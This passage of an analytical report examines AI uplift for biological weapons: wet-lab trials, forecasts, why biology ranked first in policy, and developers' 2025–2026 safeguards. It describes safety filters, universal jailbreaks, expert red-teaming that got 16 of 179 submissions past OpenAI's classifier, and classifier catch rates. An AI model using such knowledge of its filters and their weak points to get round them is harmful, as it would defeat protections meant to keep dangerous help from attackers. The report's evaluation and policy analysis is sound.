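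The choice of comparison can also change what a trial measures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November as the company prepared to release its model Beam, describes a small planning trial in which beginners used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from China. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Such a trial can help show whether releasing another model increases the risk, but it can't show whether AI helps at all, because every participant has AI. As capable models spread, developers who compare new models only with existing ones could each report no added risk while the total risk rises.

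### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Only laboratory trials can test the argument about skill directly. Anthropic's eight-person pilot in 2024 saw no uplift, but it was too small to settle the question. If Anthropic split the participants into two groups of four, the difference would have been statistically significant only with everyone succeeding in one group and nobody in the other. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, so the task was too easy to leave the model room to help. Anthropic took the result as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many had said. That is a reasonable inference for basic procedures, but the result provides little evidence about difficult ones.

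To get a better answer, Anthropic and other developers paid for a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Each funder had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They came in for 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues gave them five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out the method themselves and choose materials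 from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Seventy-six people could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Before the results were in, the researchers assumed that models would roughly double the success rate on the core tasks. A panel of specialists and superforecasters predicted a similar increase.

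| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without models and four with them. Everybody had underestimated the difficulty of the work and overestimated the help.

Because so few people finished, the trial had much less statistical power than its size suggests. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial like this would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. The main result is therefore stronger evidence against the large benefit the trial was designed to detect than against a smaller one.

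There were signs of such a benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly. They succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without models, and among participants who attended nearly every session, significantly more of those with models succeeded at this task. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. They then pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, which suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

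Participants with models lost confidence in them between the second week and the eighth, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Watching someone handle cells may teach things that a written answer cannot, which would fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

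The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into a single project. But they had only eight weeks of half-days and could not study at home, limits that a determined attacker would not face.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, complicates the trial's apparently strong support for the sceptics. It examined one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials at a computer before starting the practical work.

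The notebooks showed that many people in the AI group had requested several materials, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original records had suggested that most failed at the hands-on work, because 56 people requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The 12 who succeeded were 41 percent of those 29, about twice the 21 percent success rate implied by the original count.

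Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice at this stage, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handled badly written questions better. These findings are the best evidence so far for Casagrande's old argument that model errors protect against misuse only temporarily.

The analysis does not show that a new trial would come out differently. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice might not have raised the others' success rate to 41 percent. Even among these 29, most failed at the practical stage. The analysis attributes the failures to both the models and the participants, whereas the original result had made them seem due almost entirely to the participants.

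SecureBio has also challenged the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of students and amateurs have.

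Their distinction is useful because critics and developers had often used "tacit knowledge" to mean everything from steady hands to scientific judgement. The 2025 trial supports half of their argument. More than half of the beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot, so that skill is a poor barrier. But only about one in seventeen participants completed the core tasks, even though the equipment and materials were provided. Either those tasks need more than basic skills, or combining basic skills is hard. The students in SecureBio's examples also usually have teachers, which a lone attacker would lack.

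### How the 2023 forecast turned out

Amodei's two to three years ended in July 2026. His forecast had several parts, and they fared differently.

He was right that models would soon have much more of the relevant knowledge. But Casagrande's earlier date of 2024 for truly dangerous models was too soon, given the mistakes models were still making in 2025.

The prediction that models would fill in all the missing pieces had not come true by the spring of 2026. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates used Claude Mythos Preview to write a detailed virology procedure. Their work averaged 4.3 critical failures, and nobody produced a complete procedure. The average had been 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, so progress was uneven or the measurement was noisy, probably both. In another trial, participants planned a catastrophic attack, and graders found no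 plan that was both likely to succeed and substantially based on the model's help.

The forecast remains unproven for beginners in the laboratory. The 2025 trial used models from the start of Amodei's window, and developers had replaced most of those models by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as future work, and Reflection said its own laboratory trials were in their early stages. Such trials take so long that people have usually stopped using the models by the time the results are published.

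The clearest warning now is Anthropic's 2026 judgement that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic based this on a range of tests rather than a laboratory trial, but it fits virologists' earlier warnings that experienced people would get more out of AI.

Matheny's 2023 warning about AI that designs new pathogens has less support so far. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for new weapons, though it found the decision much less clear than for earlier models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two leading pandemic scientists whom OpenAI had asked to get ideas for new threats from GPT-6.2 Astra. The scientists found the model weak at combining known biological concepts into anything creative or new. They used only simple, open-ended questions, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might,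 so an expert who pushed the model harder could get further.

Even a large measured uplift would not translate directly into attacks, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked its panel how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a repeat of the 2025 trial found that models made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The panel thought the likelihood would double.

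## Explanations of why biology came first

Studies measuring how much AI helps people make biological weapons came too late to explain why biology ranked first, and people have offered five other explanations. A contagious weapon may be the worst thing a chatbot could help someone make. A few people who knew both AI and biosecurity may have brought the concern from one field to the other. Donors who cared about both fields may have paid for the people and institutes that raised it. Officials may have adopted the concern because they already dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Companies may have found the concern useful in arguing for rules that suited them.

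The severity of a pandemic is a reason to rank biology first. Careers, money and commercial interest would explain how people came to rank it there, but the ranking could still be correct.

### Severity and spread

Anthropic argued most fully that biological attacks could be severe in its 2025 post on biological risk. Unlike most weapons, a virus can do damage far beyond the place where an attacker releases it. The materials have also become easier to get, because synthetic DNA is cheaper, suppliers sell standardised kits and basic laboratory equipment is widely available. If a model also supplies the know-how, fewer obstacles remain. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei added that such attacks are hard to defend against. Axios quoted him as calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about".

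He had put rough numbers on the argument in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He estimated that tens of thousands of people could do such highly destructive things, and that models without safeguards could raise that number to tens of millions. If one capable person in ten million attempts an attack each year, the world should expect an attempt about once every 330 years with 30,000 capable people, and three a year with 30 million. The same calculation applies to any weapon that a model makes easier to build, but biological weapons are the greater concern because the deaths from one successful attack have no obvious upper limit.

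The calculation assumes that the newly capable people are as willing to attack as those who were already capable. It also assumes that a model can substitute for a doctorate in virology, but the 2025 laboratory trial gave little support for the second assumption.

Axios reported in July 2026 that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a pathogen. The article also cites a survey in which 272 researchers ranked 24 AI risks. They saw a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it. Both findings are weak evidence of what happened in 2023. By 2026 AI companies had spent three years building rules around biology, and their leaders had had plenty of time to persuade one another. The survey's category is also wider than biological weapons.

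Severity alone does not explain why biology came first, because some careful developers did not choose it. Brundage and colleagues had most of the reasoning in 2018 but used a rifle as their example. OpenAI's first framework had more sample tests for persuasion than for weapons, and Cohere never set a biological threshold. The 2018 example is easy to explain, because no model that year could provide useful information about virology. OpenAI's framework is harder to explain, because the company had by then tested GPT-4 on weapons and signed the White House commitments.

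Anthropic places AI and biological risk among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and says in a footnote that its staff disagree about how large the risk is. Ranking an unlikely danger first can be sensible, but it depends on a judgment about how bad the worst case would be. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed a hundredfold on the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction, so it matters which people the companies and officials were listening to.

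### Careers in both fields

Jason Matheny is the clearest example of someone who brought the two subjects together. Matheny (2017) described his career in a talk to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He had worked on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV in Asia. In 2002, when scientists first built a virus from scratch, he and most of his colleagues began to worry that someone would use the technique to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza. He started working on defences against engineered diseases, which led him to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He then joined IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, because he thought he could do more good by funding researchers smarter than he was. One IARPA programme had more than $50 million to spend on ways to recognise dangerous DNA sequences.

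Matheny was IARPA's director by December 2016, when Eaves (2017) interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and reported that the three technologies he worried about most were biosecurity, cyber and AI. IARPA had recently increased its spending on biosecurity more than on any other area. Matheny later became the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), led White House policy on technology and national security before taking over RAND in July 2022. His 2023 warnings to Congress therefore drew on concerns he had held for at least six years, and for about twenty in the case of engineered viruses.

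Amodei has also worked in both biology and AI. The biography on his website lists a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and research at Stanford's medical school before he worked on AI at Google and OpenAI. This training probably helped him understand biologists when they explained what an attacker would need. It can't be the full explanation, because he had the same training in 2018, when he co-wrote a report that barely mentioned biological weapons.

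He attributed the change to six months of working with experts while the models improved. In an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, recorded the week after his Senate testimony, he said he worried about practical knowledge that is scattered across textbooks or missing from them, such as how to tell why a procedure has failed. He was not particularly worried about frightening facts that anyone could find on Google. He put the chance of a serious problem within two or three years at perhaps "50-50", which is more tentative than his warning to the senators.

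Casagrande and Esvelt came to AI from biology. Casagrande is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, according to Bloomberg Law. Esvelt had helped develop a way of spreading engineered genes through wild populations before he turned to pandemics. Both were trained to look for biological dangers in any new technology, so it is unsurprising that they found some in chatbots, though they could still be right.

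Matheny had worked at the White House with Jeff Alstott, who moved to RAND the same year he did. In September 2023, Alstott told a Senate subcommittee about the existential risks of AI, especially those involving biology. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, responded that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Another of Matheny's White House colleagues, Ben Buchanan, specialized in AI and cybersecurity.

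Much less is documented about OpenAI. Madry's statement to the Senate listed persuasion ahead of weapons. Two members of OpenAI's board until November 2023 had ties to the same institutes. Helen Toner worked at CSET and Tasha McCauley at RAND, but their board membership is not evidence that either of them chose GPT-4's testers.

It is hard to explain the ranking by these people's careers, because they worried about many other dangers too. Matheny listed biology third among the dangers of AI in March 2023, and many effective altruists were more afraid of AI systems escaping human control. A partial answer is that biology was easier to test than loss of control. The careers would then explain how biology got onto the list, and the ease of testing would explain why it rose.

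Personal connections can also seem more significant than they are. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and new technologies, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety. Anyone with long experience in the field had therefore probably dealt with them.

In a 2017 talk, Matheny did urge effective altruists to influence policy by taking government jobs, including junior ones. He reasoned that a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision has an expected value of $1 billion. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* quotes an unnamed former Defense Department official who described what followed as a plan to "infiltrate" think tanks and government with a fear of AI doom. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny wants a wide range of views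 in policy and likes to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The talk was not secret, and it recommended jobs in global health and animal welfare as well as work on catastrophic risks.

### Grants and fellowships

Much of the money behind this work came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was working to prevent biological catastrophes well before COVID-19. Staff member Zabel (2017) wrote that effective altruists had known about biosecurity as a cause for some time but had explored it less deeply than AI.

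Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, gave the first detailed account of its spending on AI policy. The article lists these grants, among others:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | AI safety |
| CSET | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million | Launch and further support |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Staff for government offices and think tanks |
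| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |

Open Philanthropy also records a $10.5 million gift to RAND for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. He divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China, and research on emerging technology and security. The gift seems to be separate from the biosecurity grant, because Open Philanthropy files it under AI risks.

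The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to create, pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in government. Three senators leading on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing at which Amodei testified, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's findings for *Fortune*, described the influence as covert, though some of the evidence came from Horizon's own website.

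Critics saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the Open Philanthropy official in charge of AI policy sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy.

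Those named in the article disputed this. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that financial gain did not motivate it or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake to his charity. Remco Zwetsloot, the head of Horizon, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, which is slightly at odds with Zwetsloot's account, but it also said they were not expected to hold any particular worldview. The senators' offices said that senators made their own decisions, and Young's office added that his fellow did little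 work on AI.

Donors outside this network also paid for government expertise. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff at the White House science office.

The grants show that one funder was supporting work on both AI and biology, sometimes at the same institute within a month. They are weaker evidence that this funding is why biology ranked first. Politico's critics complained about attention to AI that might threaten human survival, and Open Philanthropy's money would better explain a focus on catastrophe in general than a focus on biology. The timing also weakens the case, because RAND's grants arrived in April and May 2023, after Matheny had testified to two committees and OpenAI and Anthropic had begun their expert tests, though the earlier money for CSET could have helped build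 the network.

RAND's research is also evidence against the cruder version of this explanation, that funders buy the conclusions they want. Eight months after the biosecurity grant, RAND published its study of twelve teams, whose conclusion was more reassuring than its data supported.

### RAND and Executive Order 14110

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to write President Biden's executive order. According to a September 2024 letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which includes the provisions on biology.

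Nobody disputes that RAND helped with the order. According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged this days before Biden signed it, and a spokesperson later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" but that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise when policymakers asked. These statements are compatible if Matheny's staff did the work.

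It is unclear whether RAND was responsible for biology's place in the order. Cruz noted that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made in testimony the month before. This shows close agreement, but the White House had already put biological weapons first on its list in July. Nevo told VentureBeat that his centre, which works on DNA screening and on AI in biology, was not directly involved in the order and had not known about it, though he thought the centre's work might have had an indirect influence. RAND may well have drafted some of the biological provisions, but the available accounts don't identify which passages it wrote. Cruz had a different concern, since he read Section 4 as a plan to control speech.

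The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on papers obtained under freedom of information law, which show that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it each month, which weakens the suggestion that a donor was paying for him. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean its donors were dictating anyone's views. Its example of Buchanan's influence concerned restrictions on chip exports to China, not biology.

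| Link | On the record | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and RAND | Grants in 2023 for both AI and biosecurity | The money changed RAND's conclusions |
| RAND and Executive Order 14110 | RAND gave advice and, according to Politico, drafts for Section 4 | RAND gave biology its special place in the order |
| Horizon and the Senate | Fellows worked for four senators active on AI | The fellows made those senators worry about biology |
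| Matheny and Anthropic | He joined the trust that helps choose its board in September 2023 | He influenced its choice of biology, which it had made months earlier |
| Matheny and Buchanan | Matheny hired him for AI policy | The appointment affected policy on biological weapons |

### A danger with government offices already attached

The United States already had agencies that dealt with the threat of biological attack, and Matheny listed them in his 2017 talk. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency leads the Pentagon's work against CBRN weapons, the health agency BARDA develops medicines for use after a bioterrorist attack, and intelligence agencies assess other groups' weapons programmes. Someone who warned that AI might help to make a pathogen therefore had an obvious person to contact at each agency.

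Warnings about AI and persuasion had no comparable institutions behind them, and they were politically risky. In his letter, Cruz accuses the Biden administration of using the fight against misinformation to censor Americans. Leading Republicans regard the subject as a pretext for censorship, so it is hard to put at the top of a list that both parties are supposed to accept.

Matheny and Amodei both drew on what officials already knew. In a June 2023 interview, published that December as *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Matheny said he would like to study how to put guardrails on AI and synthetic biology comparable to those on nuclear technology, which can produce either electricity or bombs. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the government's AI safety institute was probably misnamed, because its real work was to measure national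 security risks.

Familiarity can explain why weapons overtook persuasion, but not why biology overtook other weapons, because officials knew nuclear weapons and cyberattacks at least as well. Defenders of this explanation might reply that biological weapons were a familiar threat with unusually weak safeguards. Governments guard nuclear material closely, whereas in 2023 American law did not require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Familiarity did not guarantee interest, however. Schneider remarked in the same interview that biosecurity did not seem to resonate with people, even after a pandemic. Matheny blamed "pandemic fatigue" among policymakers, some of whom wanted to move on. Familiarity probably mattered more to the specialists in the White House than to Congress, where senators who heard Amodei's warning asked mostly about other things.

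### Rules that suited the companies

Some critics suspect that leading companies stressed catastrophic risks because they wanted rules that would hold back their rivals. In April 2023 Alstott emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. According to Politico, he wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not final. A month later, Altman publicly asked senators for a licensing agency. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it.

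Biological weapons are a particularly good argument for such rules, and for limits on open models, because a developer cannot take back published weights. If one careless release could lead to a pandemic, it makes sense to control every release. Occasional failures are easier to tolerate when the risk is fraud or bias.

But the companies' behaviour doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic did more than any other developer to publicise the biological danger, yet its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Meta had built its AI business around open models but still included biological weapons in its framework. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, signed the 2026 letter on DNA screening along with the heads of its competitors. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would mainly burden the richest companies, though Politico found many experts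 who disagreed. Matheny has worried about engineered viruses since 2002, long before there were AI companies to protect.

Commercial interest may have had a less visible influence, because limits on biology cost AI companies little. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic could stop its models from helping with a "very narrow range of dangerous tasks" without hurting their commercial viability. Few customers need help with dangerous viruses, but many pay for persuasive writing and computer code, so strict limits on those would cost far more. This could help to explain why OpenAI kept biology in its framework when it removed persuasion. It does not explain why OpenAI demanded more safeguards for hacking than for biology, since limits on hacking also affect a core product.

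### If 2023 had gone differently

If Anthropic had hired hackers in early 2023 instead of Gryphon's biologists, its July post would have reported six months of findings on cyberattacks, Amodei would have had a dated forecast about hacking to give the Senate, and the company's first policy would probably have named cyber as its first area of effort. OpenAI's tests, Matheny's testimony and the MIT exercise would still have supported the case for biology, which would also still have had the higher potential death toll. Most likely, the two would have shared first place for a while. The cyber-only executive order of June 2026 suggests that findings can change the ranking. But Anthropic presumably chose biology because someone there already thought it the more serious danger, and that person would still have been at the company whichever experts it hired.

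Without COVID-19, the specialists would almost certainly have raised the same concern. Matheny had changed careers over it in 2002, and Open Philanthropy was working on it by 2017. The pandemic probably affected how much staff and money they had. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it led to more federal research on defence against biological weapons, and the Biden White House built up a large biosecurity team. Without that team, the executive order might have had less detailed provisions on DNA and biological models. Developers would have had less reason to act differently without the pandemic, since their case rested on what a disease worse than COVID-19 might do. Some politicians could conceivably even have been more receptive, because there would have been no pandemic fatigue.

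OpenAI's choice of experts probably mattered least. If it had recruited no biologists, GPT-4's system card would have contained little about pathogens, and the White House, whose list resembles the card, might have worded that list differently. But Gryphon was testing Claude at the same time, and Casagrande briefed the White House himself. Even with the experts it had, OpenAI did not put biology first in 2023. A panel dominated by specialists in elections and propaganda might have kept persuasion in OpenAI's framework for longer.

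### Which explanations are compatible

The severity and careers explanations are compatible. Causing a pandemic could be the gravest misuse of AI, and people with Matheny's or Casagrande's background could still have been needed to notice when chatbots became relevant to that risk. But the careers explanation contradicts the stronger claim that any careful developer would have ranked biology first without their help.

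Funding adds to both of these, since grants can enlarge a group of people who already hold a view. The *Washington Examiner* similarly notes that donors often choose to support people who agree with them. Such funding would give the view more weight in Washington without changing anyone's mind, whether the view was right or wrong.

Familiarity with weapons of mass destruction helps explain why officials were receptive to warnings about biology, while the other explanations address why people gave those warnings, so it is compatible with all of them. It also depends on at least one of them, because officials who were ready to hear about CBRN weapons still needed someone to raise biology in particular.

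Commercial interest is compatible with the other explanations only in its modest form, in which companies sincerely feared biological weapons and also found them cheaper to guard against than persuasion. If companies had invented the danger to win favourable rules, Matheny's two decades of concern, Clark's opposition to licensing and Meta's adoption of the same threshold would all need separate explanations.

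## Whether biology stayed first once models reached the thresholds

Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 each released a model under the stricter safeguards that their frameworks reserve for dangerous abilities. Both did so because of biological weapons, though neither had shown that its model needed those safeguards. A year later, biology was no longer the only reason for such precautions. The developers' most drastic decisions of 2026, to withhold one model and to pause work on another, were about hacking.

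### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic planned its ASL-3 protections before it knew how dangerous its next model would be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier in 2025, was far enough below the threshold for CBRN weapons to need only the older protections, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore decided to use the ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they were needed, and it expected to correct mistakes along the way.

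In May Anthropic released two models. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic put the new protections only on Opus 4, so it was responding to test results as well as following a plan.

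Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though these results did not show that it had. Under the company's policy, a model keeps the lighter protections only if Anthropic can show that it is far enough below the threshold, so an unclear result leads to stronger protections. Anthropic added that it might remove the new protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

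The main protection was a set of filters, separate language models that read users' questions and Claude's answers as they appear and block harmful ones. The threshold covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its report that the filters at first dealt "exclusively" with biological ones. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic worried less about someone extracting a single fact, because an attacker would need a model's help many times over a long project. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, checked conversations afterwards and exempted some vetted organisations from the filters.

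Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, the limit slows copying and gives the company a chance to notice. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour (both invented figures), copying them would take more than four days.

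### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI reached the same point on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the model "High" in biology and chemistry, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

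The test results were mixed. On questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model scored higher than earlier ones but below the median expert score of 42 percent. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the virology test described earlier, gave the model ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The model answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. This comparison favours the newer model, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

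OpenAI also had seven specialists spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could give substantial help to graduate students and to researchers with laboratory experience. They thought less experienced people would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for someone with some experience. The evidence that the model could help was stronger for people with more training than for the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

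OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the threshold, and it based its decision on the reasoning that several small improvements could together carry a model across. This is a good argument, since a company that looked only at the latest improvement could keep releasing slightly better models and never act. But it also makes the rating hard to reverse. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, with the same admission about evidence.

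Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without such protections. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the company for acting without waiting for definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

The safeguards covered all of the model's traffic. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether each answer was safe to show. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught about 84 percent of the dangerous answers, and about 35 percent of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers. It also banned users who sought help with biological threats, and began building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

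Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates tried to get past an early version of these defences. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

The same system card rates the model's hacking ability below "High", with much less doubt than for biology. None of the models OpenAI tested could complete a simulated attack on an online shop's network, even with hints. A hacking test can include the whole attack because it takes place on computers, but a good score on a written biology test doesn't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work. Biology probably triggered the safeguards first partly because it was harder to test, so OpenAI could rule out a serious hacking danger but not a biological one.

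### Models held back in 2026

In 2026 the clarity of hacking tests had the opposite effect, because models began to pass them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview attributes the decision not to release the model generally largely to its hacking skills. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software through Project Glasswing, and reported that the model had already found thousands of such flaws.

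The system card expresses much less concern about biology, and biological risk would not have prevented Mythos Preview's general release. With its safeguards in place, Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It believed the risk from new ones would remain low even if everybody could use the model, though it was substantially uncertain about this.

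Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June, had filters for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passed risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic estimated that the filters affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

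The filters restricted biologists more than that average suggests. The hacking filters targeted attacks, broadly defined, but Fable 5 passed on most requests about biology and chemistry of any kind. Anthropic said it went beyond its older, narrower filters because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, outperformed specialised biological models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

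This worry is much wider than the one behind the 2025 filters, which Anthropic built mainly to stop beginners from making known weapons. It also made the safeguards more expensive for the company, because many customers want help with biology, and Anthropic was advertising how good the model was at drug design in the same announcement. By August, Anthropic had narrowed the filters considerably.

Access to Mythos 5 depended on a person's field. Partners in Project Glasswing got it without the hacking filters, while Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use it without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters on. After the launch, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service attributes the suspension of a model with advanced hacking abilities to the government, and this is probably the same suspension.

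| Date | Model | What the developer did | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Released it with filters and tighter security | Biological weapons |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Released it with filters, monitoring and bans | Biology and chemistry |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Withheld it from the public | Mainly hacking |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Released it with filters | Hacking; biology and chemistry; distillation |
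| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Limited it to vetted partners | Hacking, with separate plans for biologists |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Paused internal work that did not meet new security rules | Hacking |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Limited it to vetted organisations | Hacking and biology |

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* names both cybersecurity and biology as areas where people could misuse the model. By then, biology had become a stated reason for withholding a model from the public, about seven months after hacking had.

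### The next field to secure?

OODA Loop's *All it will take is one screw-up* summarizes a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that industry leaders and biosecurity specialists increasingly expect biology to be the next field that needs securing after cybersecurity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing more to test for biological risks and control access.

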